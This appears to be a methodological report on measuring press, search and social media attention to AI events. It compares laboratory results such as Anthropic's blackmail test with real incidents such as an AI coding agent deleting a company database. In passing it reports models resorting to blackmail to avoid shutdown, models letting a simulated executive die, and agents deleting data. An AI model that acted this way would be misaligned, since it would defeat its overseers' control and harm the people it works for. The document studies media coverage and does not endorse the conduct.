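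"Replit" is a moderately specific search term. The company also appears in funding news and comparisons of coding tools, but combining its name with "database" and a word for deletion should make the search fairly precise. It may still return false hits from April 2026, when articles about the PocketOS deletion may mention Replit's as a precedent. The search would also miss articles that refer only to "an AI coding agent" or name the customer instead of Replit.

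A fair comparison therefore requires writing and testing a separate search for each event, then correcting each count for that search's precision and recall. The searches should be final before anyone compares the totals, because the researcher may otherwise be tempted to keep adjusting any search that gives an unwelcome result.

### Removing copies

News agencies such as the Associated Press and Reuters supply the same story to hundreds of outlets, and newspaper groups post one article on all their local sites. An archive may count each copy. To find copies, software can split each article into overlapping runs of, say, five words and calculate what percentage of runs two articles share. If they share more than about 70%, the researcher can treat them as one article. Comparing headlines is less reliable, because editors often rewrite them and leave the text alone. The 70% threshold is a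 matter of judgement, and a translation or a thorough rewrite will still count as a new article.

Suppose a search for a hypothetical event returns 800 hits. The readers find that 90% of their sample is relevant, so about 720 of the hits cover the event. Of these, 55% are copies of other articles in the set. That leaves 720 × 0.45 = 324 distinct articles, about 40% of the original hits.

A second invented event returns only 500 hits, but 95% are relevant and only 20% of those are copies, so it has 380 distinct articles. This is more than the first event has, even though the first has far more hits. Distinct articles show how often journalists chose to write about an event, but copies are also informative because they show how widely the stories spread. For example, an agency report written by one newsroom may reach many people if 400 local sites post it automatically.

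These figures are also approximate. If the 90% comes from reading 100 articles, the true precision could easily be anywhere from 83% to 94%, and the 324 anywhere from about 300 to 340.

### Subtracting the baseline and dividing by all AI coverage

For an event at a company that is always in the news, the researcher may have only a raw daily count and too many articles to check. Excess coverage is then a rough alternative to hand-checking:

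excess coverage = hits in the window − (average daily hits before the event × days in the window)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "Hugging Face" appeared in an average of 30 articles a day during the four weeks before the attack became public, and in a total of 1,100 articles during the two weeks after. The baseline for two weeks is 30 × 14 = 420 articles, so the excess is 680. Whole weeks work best for both periods because newspapers publish less at weekends.

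This method is accurate only if the company's ordinary coverage would have stayed the same. If a popular new model had appeared on Hugging Face in the same fortnight, the formula would count articles about it as coverage of the attack. Coverage of a similar company can serve as a check. If articles mentioning GitHub, which hosts software code, also rose by a third, some of the increase for Hugging Face was probably unrelated to the attack.

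Researchers should not correct for unrelated coverage twice. Once readers have removed every article that isn't about the event, the baseline is zero, because nobody could write about the event before it became public. The count in the worked example would stay at 324 articles. A baseline would still matter if the readers had accepted any article about AI systems threatening people. If two such articles a day had appeared before the event, researchers would subtract 28 from the count for a 14-day window, leaving 296.

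The last step is to divide the event's article count by the number of all AI articles in the same window, because journalists write about AI more in some periods than in others. If the press published 12,000 distinct articles about AI during the fortnight, the event's 324 articles are 2.7% of the total. An event a year later might get 432 articles, but if AI coverage has doubled to 24,000 articles, its share is only 1.8%. Both the event count and the total must come from the same outlets and have duplicates removed in the same way.

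Counts and shares of news coverage can move in opposite directions. On *AIM*, the front page of its monitor, the OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Someone could quote the count to argue that incidents increasingly dominate the news, and an opponent could quote the share in reply. For comparing laboratory results with real incidents, the share is the better measure of how much attention an event got relative to other AI news at the time. It is less useful for showing what general readers see, because they may see more AI stories of every kind than a year earlier, so the count should appear next to it.

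### Choosing the window

An event often becomes public some time after it happens, then returns to the news when someone investigates it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 incidents in the AIID involving self-driving vehicles and found an average reporting delay of 170 days. A 30-day window starting on the day of the incident would miss all the coverage of many such cases.

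Counts of news coverage should start on the day an event was disclosed, not the day a database added it. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that many of the 109 records the AIID added between February and April 2026 describe older events that its editors had missed. Coverage of those events may have ended long before the records appeared.

The main window for the Hugging Face attack would start on 16 July 2026, with OpenAI's 21 July statement marked inside it. The Senate hearing on 30 September should have a separate short window, because coverage of a hearing is partly a response to politicians.

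Counting coverage over two windows, 14 days and 90 days, is better than using only one. The 14-day window captures the first burst of coverage and leaves little time for other events to interfere. The 90-day window shows whether coverage lasted, but it also includes coverage of later, related events. For the blackmail test, these would include the June study of 16 models. For the Hugging Face attack, they would include Anthropic's 30 July disclosure of three breaches, which many journalists will have compared with the attack. The readers who check articles for relevance can assign each of these articles to one event or the other.

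Coverage of each event must also be counted over the same length of time. The 90-day window for the Hugging Face attack runs until 13 October 2026. Anyone who counts before then has to shorten the windows for older events to match, or the count for the blackmail test will include extra weeks of articles.

### Front pages, broadcasts and readership

An article count gives a newspaper's lead story the same weight as a paragraph on page 17. Researchers need to measure prominence separately, for example by counting the front pages on which an event appeared. Paid archives often give page numbers for printed papers. News sites' home pages change several times a day, so researchers need copies saved at fixed hours.

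Broadcast time has to be measured separately from articles. For example, David Sacks criticised the blackmail test on television, but an article count would record only the web story about the interview. Researchers can use transcripts or captions to add up the minutes that programmes spent on an event. Counting programmes instead would give a ten-minute interview the same weight as a ten-second headline.

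Weighting each article by the size of the outlet's audience gives some idea of reach. The OECD ranks outlets by their standing in their own country, but only to choose the three articles a language model uses to write an event's summary. The ranking doesn't affect the number of articles. Even a good audience figure describes the whole site rather than the individual article. Millions of people may visit a newspaper's website on a day when a few thousand open its story about a test at Anthropic. If the press wrote more about laboratory results but put real incidents on front pages, both camps could cite the coverage as evidence, and combining article counts and front-page placement into one score would hide the disagreement.

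### Reports per incident

The published figure closest to news volume is the average number of reports per incident. The databases themselves don't give one consistent answer:

| Incidents | Date or period | Incidents | Reports | Reports per incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID, all | August 2024 | 721 | 3,545 | 4.9 |
| AIID, all | October 2025 | 1,200 | 5,300 | 4.4 |
| AIID, self-driving vehicles | July 2014 to February 2025 | 75 | 565 | 7.5 |
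| AIID, matching Ledford's search terms | August 2024 | 126 | 1,183 | 9.4 |
| AIID, labour-related | August 2024 | 57 | 533 | 9.4 |
| OECD monitor, American workers affected | January 2023 to August 2024 | 600 | 6,744 | 11.2 |

The October 2025 totals and the vehicle figures come from Abraham and colleagues, and the rest from Ledford. The table lists two and a half times as many articles per labour incident in the OECD's monitor as per average incident in the AIID, but this doesn't show that the labour incidents drew that much more coverage. Event Registry gathers articles automatically from a large set of outlets, while nobody tries to find every article about an event for the AIID. The OECD's set is also limited to one country and one affected group, and 35% of its events were future threats, which had not yet harmed anyone.

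Even within the AIID, the labour incidents appear to have drawn about twice the usual number of reports. The search method probably explains this, because an incident with twenty reports has more chances to contain the word "hiring" than an incident with one. The incidents that matched Ledford's terms but were unrelated to labour also averaged 9.4 reports, so the subject doesn't seem to be the cause. The same bias can arise in any study that uses a keyword search to find events and then counts the articles about them.

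The fall from 4.9 to 4.4 reports is no better as evidence that the press was losing interest. If the AIID's editors search for obscure events, the average drops even when journalists behave as before. Atherton describes such searches in early 2026, covering news from the Balkans and elsewhere in southeastern Europe. Yearly totals have similar problems. In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) attribute a dip in the AIID's 2022 reports to limited data collection rather than to fewer incidents.

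A database's own publications can also prompt news coverage that the database later collects. Abraham and colleagues describe an informal AIID blog post stating that fraud with deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) had become "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran an article about the post, calling it a study in the headline. Such an article is some evidence of interest in deepfakes, but it shouldn't count as coverage of any one fraud.

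These averages hide large differences between events. Ledford notes that some stories, such as the Hollywood strikes, drew very heavy coverage regardless of how exposed workers in that industry were to harm from AI. A few such stories can raise the average well above the coverage a typical incident gets, so the median, the middle value when incidents are ranked by coverage, should appear beside it.

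### Which AI risks the press covers

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the events in its monitor into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Over time, some themes gained share, some lost it, and others rose and fell. A theme's share can fall even as the number of articles about it rises. The themes group events by subject, so a laboratory result about hacking and a real break-in could both fall under cyberattacks.

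The two studies that drew on GDELT and Media Cloud examined which risks journalists mention when writing about the negative effects of AI. In the six-country study, Allaham and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the effects described in 12,385 articles into seven categories. Misuse by malicious actors was the most common category in Australia, the United Kingdom, Israel and India, appearing in 34% to 39% of articles in each country. Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common in South Africa (44.6%) and the United States (37.3%). Coverage of AI safety, failures and limitations, the category that would most naturally include a model blackmailing an engineer, was highest in Israel (21.4%) and the United States (20.0%).

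The 27-country study used different categories. Allaham and colleagues found that 50.6% of its 16,312 articles mentioned societal risks, which include job losses and political deception, and 32.9% mentioned legal and rights-related risks. Only 7.2% mentioned existential risks, which include loss of control over AI systems. Environmental risks appeared in 1.9% of articles, which suggests that economic concerns make up most of the smaller study's combined socioeconomic and environmental category.

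GPT-4o was less reliable at this second task. Compared with the researchers' own labels for 1,060 effects, it put 14.6% in a plainly wrong category, and the researchers dropped six of the twelve categories because it missed too many cases. The two studies also can't confirm each other as independent studies could, because the same three people carried out both, with almost the same keywords and over the same period.

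Neither study shows whether laboratory results or real incidents get more coverage. Their categories describe the type of risk, so a test in which a model escapes human control and a real escape would be put in the same category. The articles they counted also stop in October 2024, seven months before the blackmail test. At most, they suggest that stories about AI systems acting against their makers made up a minority of the coverage before the events that now dominate the argument.

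In their six-country study, Allaham and colleagues found that, among American articles on AI safety and failures, left-leaning outlets tended to write about unreliable systems with weak safeguards, while right-leaning ones concentrated on dangerous capabilities and human extinction. Outlets rated right or right-centre supplied about 28% of the American articles, and those rated left or left-centre about 66%. If the two groups also differ in how much they cover tests and accidents, the mix of outlets could determine which type of event gets more coverage in the sample, so the researcher should repeat the count for each group separately.

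## Measuring search interest

Searches show which events made people curious enough to look something up, while news counts record what journalists chose to publish. The usual source is Google Trends, a free tool that charts interest in a search term over time. It doesn't give the number of searches, and its figures are easy to misread. *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences*, by Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons, reviewed 360 studies that used the tool. Most didn't test whether their search terms measured the right thing, or consider whether a second download would give the same figures.

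### How Google Trends produces its figures

Google takes a random sample of searches and calculates what share of them were for the chosen term, in a given place on a given day. It then divides each day's share by the highest share in the chart, multiplies by 100 and rounds:

share on a day = sampled searches for the term ÷ all sampled searches in that place on that day

index on a day = 100 × share on that day ÷ highest share in the chart, rounded to a whole number

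A chart can hold up to five terms, and the highest share is then the highest that any of them reached.

If two events are charted separately, the search index for each peaks at 100, so the charts can't show which event more people looked up. Suppose that 40 in every million searches are about one event on its busiest day, and 10 in every million a week later. Its index falls from 100 to 25. An event with a tenth of the interest, falling from 4 per million to 1 per million, produces the same chart.

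Google shows zero when a term falls below an undisclosed threshold, and it rounds values under 0.5 down to zero, so a zero doesn't mean that nobody searched. A laboratory result that only specialists noticed may produce nothing but zeros.

In its FAQ, Google says it adds small random fluctuations to Trends data to protect users' privacy, and warns that a lone spike in a rarely searched term may be just this noise. Trends leaves out repeated searches by the same person within a short time and searches that Google's own AI features run in the background. It also misses questions that people ask a chatbot instead of googling. If people have moved their questions about the news to chatbots faster than their other searches, Trends will understate interest in events from 2026 relative to those from 2025.

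### Putting events on a common scale

Two events in the same chart are already on the same scale. For a list of ten events, the researcher needs an anchor, an everyday term with steady interest that appears in every chart. With "ketchup" as the anchor and invented figures, two charts of the same place and period might give:

| Chart | Event's peak | Anchor's average | Peak ÷ anchor's average |
|---|---|---|---|
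| Event A and "ketchup" | 100 | 25 | 4 |
| Event B and "ketchup" | 40 | 80 | 0.5 |

Event A drew 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 times the peak interest of event B. Because of rounding, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 7.7 to 8.3. This uncertainty grows quickly when the anchor is much more popular than the event. If event B had peaked at 1, its true value could have been anything from 0.5 to 1.5, a threefold range.

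In *Calibration of Google Trends Time Series*, West (2020) charted search interest in five Bavarian towns together, and Munich was so much more popular that the small town of Arnstorf showed zero all year. He solved this with a series of anchors of increasing popularity. If searches for an event peak at half the level of one anchor, and that anchor peaks at 0.4 times the level of a more popular one, then searches for the event peak at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 times the level of the more popular one. By multiplying such ratios, West found that Munich was about 2% as popular as "facebook" and Arnstorf about 0.003%.

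Each multiplication also adds rounding error, so West discarded any comparison between anchors in which either term peaked below 10. He calculated that the errors are smallest when each anchor is about 37% as popular as the next. With the anchors in place, he needed only about two requests on average to add another town.

The blackmail test and the Hugging Face attack are 14 months apart. Google Trends gives daily figures only for periods shorter than nine months, as *Forced Migration and Information-Seeking Behavior on Wikipedia* (2025) notes, so a chart that covers both events will show weekly or coarser figures. Weekly figures flatten short bursts. Search interest that reaches 70 on one day and is zero on the other six averages 10 for the week, the same as interest that stays at 10 every day.

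The researcher can instead make a separate daily chart for each event, with the same anchor term, "ketchup", in both. The comparison works only if people searched for ketchup about as often in summer 2026 as in spring 2025. A long weekly chart of "ketchup" beside a few other everyday terms can help check this.

Google (2025) has announced an early version of a data service that would remove most of this work. Its figures keep the same scale across requests and give daily values going back about five years. They still aren't counts of searches, and researchers have to apply for access.

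### Averaging repeated downloads

The same request can give different figures on different days because Google draws a new sample. Google doesn't disclose how large the samples are, and Hölzl and colleagues got no reply when they asked. If a sample contained a million searches from one day, a term that made up 10 in every million searches that day could easily appear anywhere from 4 to 16 times. For a term that made up 1,000 in every million, chance would usually change the result by no more than about 6%. The figures for obscure events are therefore much less reliable than those for famous ones.

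*The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models* (2021) recommends downloading the data many times and averaging the results. For the search term "GDP Growth", averages of different sets of samples had a correlation of about 0.95 in the United States and 0.92 in Brazil. The downloads have to take place on different days because Google's servers store each result for 24 hours, according to *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025). Repeating a request within that time returns identical figures, which could make the data seem perfectly stable.

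It is safer to find the peak after averaging the downloads. The researcher divides the event's figures by the anchor's average in each download, averages the results for each day across downloads, and then finds the highest day. Taking each download's peak first would pick out chance spikes and exaggerate the interest in rarely searched events. If the samples are independent, averaging 16 downloads reduces the random error to about a quarter of that in a single download, but it can't remove an error that affects every download.

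### Search terms and topics

Google Trends lets users chart either a search term, which covers particular words, or a topic, which groups different ways of searching for the same thing. For example, the topic for Munich includes searches for "München" and the Italian "Monaco di Baviera". Topics are useful for comparing countries, but Moon and Barlev (2026) point out in *Google search data for psychological scientists* that Google doesn't reveal which words a topic includes. Researchers can't read a sample of the matching searches to measure precision, as they can with news articles.

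Company and product names are too broad as search terms, just as they are in news archives, because most people who type "Claude" or "Hugging Face" into Google probably want to use the product. "Claude blackmail" is more specific, but it misses anyone who typed "AI threatens engineer". Hölzl and colleagues make the same point with the pandemic, which people looked up as "coronavirus", "covid" or "pandemic" at different times. A fair way to choose the terms is to show people outside the study a short summary of each event and ask what they would type to find out more. The researcher can then use the same number of terms for each event, say the three most common answers, so that no event has an advantage from being searched under more wordings.

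Google's Trending Now page lists searches that are rising rapidly in each of more than 100 countries, so researchers can use it to check for interest in an event without choosing search terms in advance. Whether an event made the list is a crude measure, but it could reveal that people were searching for the event in words the researchers hadn't thought of.

### Peak and total interest

An event can draw a short burst of searches or a smaller number every day for weeks. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a study of which people and events language models recognise, separates the two with a simple formula. It applies the formula to Wikipedia page views, but it works for searches as well:

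effective duration in days = total interest ÷ peak interest

Suppose that, on a common scale, one event's daily search interest peaks at 100 and totals 300, while another's peaks at 40 and totals 1,200. Dividing the total by the peak gives effective durations of three and 30 days. The first event drew two and a half times the peak interest, but the second drew four times the total. If laboratory results tend to look like the first event and real incidents like the second, people arguing that either kind draws more attention could pick the measure that supports their claim, so a comparison should report both.

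The effective duration doesn't need an anchor. Google's scaling multiplies the peak and the total by the same number, which cancels out when the total is divided by the peak. Researchers can therefore use separate charts to compare how long interest in two events lasted, but not how much interest each event drew. Small errors still matter, because wrongly recording 1 instead of 0 for 80 days adds 80 to the total. If people were searching for a term before the event, the researcher has to subtract that baseline first.

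### The plateau in the summer of 2025

On 5 June 2025, search interest in "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on Google Trends. It stayed high through 1 August, then dropped sharply the next day and went back to growing slowly. The cause remains unexplained.

This rise could be mistaken for a reaction to the blackmail test, which Anthropic had disclosed two weeks earlier. A monthly chart would show an ordinary May followed by two months of high interest, as it would if the public had reacted strongly and stayed worried. The result would also depend on the window chosen. A 14-day window starting on 22 May ends on 4 June, the day before the jump, but a 90-day window includes all 58 days of the plateau. Suppose the index stood at 10 before the jump and 25 during the plateau. The plateau would add 15 × 58 = 870 to the 90-day total, while a real burst of 20 extra points a day for five days in late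 May would add only 100.

People who think real incidents draw more attention could make the same mistake. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts. One online commentator noticed that search interest in "AI risk" had reached a record, attributed about 70% of the peak to Grok, and concluded that the incident had been something of a warning shot. But search interest had already been high for weeks before the posts.

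Another suggestion was that people were reading up for a European Commission consultation on high-risk AI systems. The consultation opened on 6 June, a day after the jump, and its six weeks would have ended about two weeks before the drop.

Interest in a news story usually rises within a day or two and then fades. Steady interest with a sudden start and end looks more like a computer program that ran the same searches every day until someone turned it off, or a temporary change in how Google processed the data. Google acknowledges that Trends can, in rare cases, include automated searches. Several checks could help to tell a public reaction from an artefact (a false pattern produced by the way the data are collected):

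- Unrelated terms: if "food safety" and "flood risk" jumped on the same day, Google probably changed its method. TickerTrends' *Correcting the Signal* describes such a case, in which surges of the same shape appeared across unrelated search terms one October. TickerTrends sells corrected data, so it has an interest in finding faults, but anyone who saved the charts can check the claim.
- Specific terms: if the blackmail test had sent people looking for "AI safety", searches for "Claude blackmail" should have risen too, and should have done so around 22 May.
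- Places and weekdays: a public reaction should appear in many English-speaking countries and probably weaken at weekends. A program could produce a rise in one place, at the same level every day.
- A later download: if the plateau has shrunk or vanished, Google has probably corrected the data since.
- Other sources: if people really were more curious about AI safety for eight weeks, visits to Wikipedia articles on the subject should have risen on about the same dates.

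If these checks point to an artefact, the researcher should drop the two terms or exclude those 58 days for every event. Terms that name a particular event are safer because a program that searches for "AI risk" doesn't affect them.

### Wikipedia page views

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, publishes daily counts of how often people open each article, from July 2015 onward. These are absolute numbers, so they need no anchor or averaging. They also seem to work better for obscure subjects. *Forced Migration and Information-Seeking Behavior on Wikipedia* compared Ukrainian-language views of articles about 19 Polish cities with Google searches for the same cities in Ukraine. The two sources followed similar patterns for the big cities, but Google's data were noisier for the smaller ones.

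Wikipedia page views and searches aren't independent measures. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025) reports that almost 78% of the traffic arriving at Wikipedia comes from search engines. If both measures rise after an event, some people are being counted twice.

Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* reports that Wikimedia noticed unusually high traffic around May 2025 and traced it to bots designed to pass as people. Wikimedia then improved its detection and reclassified the traffic from March to August, which covers the months around the blackmail test. Anyone using figures saved before that correction could mistake bot traffic for a public reaction to the test.

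Pew Research Center (2026) also excludes any article with less than 5% or more than 95% of its views from mobile devices, since such extremes suggest bots. It leaves out the article on Cleopatra too, because Google's voice assistant inflated its views by suggesting her as an example query. Renamed articles are a smaller problem, which *Regularity in Cryptocurrency Market Cycles* (2026) handles by adding the views of every redirect, an old or alternative title that leads to the same article.

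Wikimedia found that human page views had fallen from a year earlier, and it thinks AI search and social media are part of the reason. A later event could therefore get fewer views than an earlier one even if the public was equally interested in both. Dividing an article's views by all human views of the same language edition on the same days corrects for the general decline.

The main weakness of Wikipedia page views is that many events have no article of their own. Someone curious about the blackmail test may end up on the article about Claude or Anthropic, where their visit is counted with those of people who want to know what the product does or who founded the company. Views of an article about a particular attack come only from people interested in that attack. Comparing the two would favour the attack because Wikipedia's editors gave it an article, which they usually do when an event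 has already had a lot of coverage. If an article appears a week after the event, views from the busiest days are also missing.

Views can also split between related articles. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* gives the example of Tyre Nichols, whose killing and the protests that followed have separate Wikipedia articles. The best option is to compare events that each have their own article, and to include the views of any related articles. For other pairs, the researcher can measure how far views of each company's article rise above their usual level. This will miss small events, because a few thousand extra readers are hard to see in the traffic of a very popular article.

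### Whether searches measure public attention

Political scientists have used search data to measure public attention since at least 2011, when Joseph Ripberger proposed the method. Jonathan Mellon tested it in 2013 and 2014. According to Hölzl and colleagues' summary of his results, carefully chosen terms could track public attention to immigration, terrorism and the economy, but many terms that seemed just as plausible could not. His results support the method only for tested terms, and nobody seems to have tested "AI safety" or "Claude blackmail" in this way.

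Some research on AI incidents doesn't separate public attention from media attention. Abraham and colleagues used worldwide searches for "deepfake" to estimate how much publicity had inflated the number of reported deepfake incidents. Treating the two kinds of attention as the same may be reasonable for their purpose, but in this comparison it would rule out the possibility that the press covers laboratory results heavily while the public looks up real incidents, or the reverse.

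Rafe and Das (2026), in *Coupled-NeuralHP*, come closest to validating search interest as a measure of attention to AI. They combined American searches for 20 AI-related terms from 2014 to 2023 into one monthly index. They compared this index with the share of Americans who told Pew they had heard a lot about AI, and found a correlation of 0.57.

The correlation comes from only three points in time, though it sounds moderately strong. Three pairs of random numbers would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about 61% of the time, and a three-point correlation has to exceed 0.99 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Rafe and Das present the comparison as descriptive, and their model doesn't use the survey data.

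Even a strong correlation would have shown only that searches rise and fall with general awareness of AI. Attention to a single event may last days rather than years. Testing whether searches measure that attention would require asking people what they had heard about each event, for many more than three events.

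## Measuring spread on social media and what people noticed

Many people come across an AI story in a social media feed and never look it up, so they leave no trace in a news archive or on Google Trends. Social media platforms record some of this attention, but they count several different things:

| Count | What it shows | What can inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | How much people wrote about the event | A few very active accounts |
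| Distinct accounts | How many took part | Bots, and people with several accounts |
| Shares | How many passed the story on | People who share it to mock it |
| Views | How often a post appeared on a screen | Glances and repeat views |
| Comments | How much discussion a post started | A long quarrel between two people |

Distinct accounts are the best measure of how many people joined in, and their number can be much smaller than the number of posts. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) counted posts about the Chinese language model DeepSeek R1 in 17 communities on Bluesky, a smaller rival of X. In an engineering community of 2,411 accounts, 7.3% posted about the model, 3.48 times each on average, or about 176 accounts and 610 posts. A single account wrote 137 of those posts, more than a fifth. The most active account in each of two AI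 communities also wrote 137, so this is probably the same person counted in three communities.

Views come closest to measuring how many people saw a post, but X counts every time a logged-in user sees it, including repeat views by the same user. View counts only go up, so each figure also needs a date. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that a seven-post thread in which researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic had 169 million views five days later. If that figure adds up the views of all seven posts, someone who read the whole thread counts seven times. The blog puts the total at 28 times the views of Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. A resignation is neither a laboratory result nor a real incident, so a comparison limited to those two types could miss some of the most widely seen AI stories.

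### What researchers can collect

Bluesky is the easiest of the large platforms to study. Huynh and colleagues used its official data interface to collect 19 months of public posts and records of who follows whom. They found the accounts through "starter packs", lists of accounts that users recommend to newcomers. Prominent accounts are overrepresented in these lists, so the results don't describe Bluesky's users as a whole.

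Researchers studying Reddit may have to rely on data that others have collected. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) took 5.7 million posts from an existing web crawl and used a language model to pick out 575,000 about harms from AI. They left out comments because the crawl had captured only some of them. They warn that Reddit's users are younger, more male, more American and more educated than the public.

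This dataset has two further problems for comparing laboratory results with real incidents. Rowe and colleagues kept posts about hypothetical harms only if the writer clearly expressed something like anxiety or dread. This rule would exclude a joke about the blackmail test but keep a complaint about a deleted database. They also chose the 1,000 forums with the highest share of posts about AI harm in May and June 2026, so the dataset is missing posts from any forum that discussed the blackmail test heavily in May 2025 but had gone quiet a year later. Both choices make sense for tracking the harms that users experience now, but they would bias a comparison towards real incidents and recent events.

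The other platforms are harder to use. X ended free access for academics in 2023 and charges for bulk data, though anyone can read the view count on a public post. YouTube provides a public video's current totals for free up to a daily limit, but not their history, so a researcher who wants daily figures has to start saving them when the video appears. TikTok has a research interface, mainly for approved academic and non-profit researchers. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data, but only to study risks within the EU.

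A researcher can count distinct accounts fairly well on Bluesky, less well on Reddit, and only at some expense on X, where many AI stories spread first. Adding the platforms' totals together would be a mistake, because a view on TikTok and a post on Bluesky are different acts, and one person may appear in both counts.

### Bots, paid clips and ranking

Some social media accounts are automated. To find them, researchers can look for accounts that post around the clock, accounts created on the same day, and groups of accounts that post identical text. None of these signs is proof, so it is better to run the count with and without the suspected accounts than to simply delete them.

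People can also pay for views. Richardson, in the newsletter *highly flammable*, describes a trade in "clippers", people paid to post short clips so that the clips seem to spread on their own, and mentions a streamer who admitted spending about $1.4 million. An AI company or a campaign group could pay to spread a story that suited it in the same way. Payment is hard to detect from outside, though many new accounts posting the same clip within an hour would be suspicious.

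Even without bots or payment, a view count partly depends on how widely the platform chooses to show a post. One famous account can also raise the count. The OECD's *Claude AI's Hypothetical Endorsement of Harm Sparks Safety Concerns* (2026) describes an exchange in which Claude, answering a user's hypothetical question, gave a logical case for killing a human to reach its goal. The exchange went viral, and Elon Musk, who owns X and runs a company that competes with Anthropic, called it "troubling". According to Green's *When AI Blackmail Goes Viral*, he had also responded "Yikes" to the 2025 study of 16 models.

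That exchange doesn't fit any of the three types of event. Nobody was harmed, so it isn't a real incident, and a user rather than a researcher thought up the scenario. Anyone measuring spread will find many such stories and need a rule for counting them. The simplest rule is to list them separately. Adding them to the laboratory results would credit researchers with attention that users created.

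### How one post leads to another

Posts about an event have two causes. Some people post because they saw the news elsewhere, and others because they saw someone else's post. Self-exciting models, also called Hawkes processes, separate the two by assuming that each post raises the chance of more posts for a while:

rate of new posts now = background rate + the boosts remaining from all earlier posts

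In symbols, a common version is:

λ(t) = μ + Σ n β e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the rate at which outside news prompts posts, and the sum runs over every earlier post, with tᵢ the time of that post. The number n is how many further posts each post triggers on average, and β sets how quickly its influence fades. If n is below 1, the burst dies out, and the expected total is:

total posts = posts prompted by outside news ÷ (1 − n)

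Suppose outside news prompts 200 posts about each of two events. If n is 0.5 for the first event and 0.9 for the second, the first ends up with 400 posts and the second with 2,000. The news reached people equally well in both cases, but people passed the second story on more. Dramatic stories probably have a higher n, which is another reason to match events on how striking they are.

The estimate of n is easy to get wrong. If a newspaper publishes a second article a day after the first, it may set off a new wave of posts, and a model with a constant background rate will attribute the new posts to the earlier ones.

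### The DeepSeek release on Bluesky

Huynh and colleagues used a related model that treats a topic somewhat like an infection. An account became "infected" when it posted the word "deepseek" and recovered after 24 hours without posting it again. They knew which accounts each person followed, so they could estimate how often people started posting the word when nobody they followed was posting it. They fitted the model separately to each of the 17 groups, six defined by interest in AI and 11 by academic discipline, over the 59 days from 1 January to 1 March 2025.

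Some of the results for groups with enough data were:

| Community | Accounts that posted about DeepSeek | Direct response | Peak spreading potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI interest | 21.1% | 52 times | 1.43 |
| Pro-AI activists | 19.8% | 112 times | 1.81 |
| Anti-AI activists | 16.0% | 110 times | 1.08 |
| Computer science | 9.7% | 78 times | 1.46 |
| Economics | 5.1% | 342 times | 1.03 |
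| Sociology and anthropology | 2.7% | 505 times | 1.40 |
| Genetics and biotechnology | 2.0% | 76 times | 0.74 |

The direct response is how many times more likely an account was to start posting, without prompting from the accounts it followed, on the day of the event than at a quiet time. Spreading potential works like the reproduction number of a disease. Posts can set off a growing number of others within the group only if the spreading potential is above 1.

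Direct response and spreading potential don't rise and fall together. Activists for and against AI reacted to the news almost equally, but the topic then spread further among the supporters, whose posting peaked more than a day later. Economists had one of the strongest direct responses, but their spreading potential was only slightly above 1. The sociologists' figure of 505 is probably so high largely because they had seldom mentioned DeepSeek before, since any measure of relative increase exaggerates attention to a rarely mentioned subject. Fewer than 3% of them posted about it at all.

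The model has weaknesses that its makers acknowledge. It overestimated the number of participants in the general AI group by a factor of 2.4, because it counts people who return to the topic as new participants. The published figures have no margins of error, so small differences between groups may be due to chance. A product release is also weak evidence of how a laboratory result or a real incident would spread. But the code is public, and applying it to the blackmail test or the Hugging Face attack would mainly require new keywords.

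The study also helps in choosing which dates to measure. DeepSeek released the model on 20 January, but public attention peaked around 27 January, when its app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's American app store and Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value. Attention rose slightly soon after the release among groups close to AI, such as computer scientists and AI researchers, but most other groups stayed quiet for another week. A seven-day window starting on the release date would have ended on 26 January, just before most people noticed.

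Huynh and colleagues therefore started the event on 27 January, a date they took from app rankings, the stock market and press coverage rather than from the posts themselves. A comparison of laboratory results and real incidents can't copy this exactly, because press coverage is one of the things it measures. It makes more sense to keep the disclosure date as the start of the main window and add a second window that starts when the story first appears in any of a fixed list of general newspapers. The gap between the two dates shows how long a story stayed among specialists. Starting each event on its busiest day would be worse, since even an event the public ignored has a busiest day.

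### A clip revives the blackmail test

In February 2026, almost nine months after Anthropic disclosed the blackmail test, a video clip renewed attention to it. The clip showed Daisy McGregor, Anthropic's UK policy chief, speaking two months earlier at the Sydney Dialogue, a technology and security conference held on 4 and 5 December (Bassi, 2025, *As technology contest accelerates, let’s be among those who shape the rules*). She said that Claude had extreme reactions if told it would be shut down, and that it could resort to blackmail. She also said yes when asked whether it had been ready to kill someone.

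NDTV's *This AI Model "Was Ready To Kill Someone" When Told It Would* (2026) is the best source for how the clip spread. It reports that the video had resurfaced, and it reproduces an 11 February post that announced the video as breaking news. The article itself calls the findings "a startling new revelation". Digital Watch's *Safety experiments spark debate over Anthropic’s Claude AI model* covers the same remarks much more soberly and stresses that the scenarios were fictional, but it doesn't mention the clip.

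Neither article gives a view count. The only available figure is from Green, who writes that the copy shared by ControlAI, an advocacy organisation, reached 3.7 million views on X, but doesn't say when he read the number. The post that NDTV reproduces came from a different account, so 3.7 million may leave out many views. However, adding up the views of every copy would count some people more than once.

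Not all of those views can be attributed to the blackmail test either, because the clip brought up two earlier laboratory results. The question about killing seems to refer to the June 2025 study of 16 models, in which some models let a trapped executive die in a simulation. Green says that everything McGregor described had been in the Claude Opus 4 system card, but the simulated killing came from the later study.

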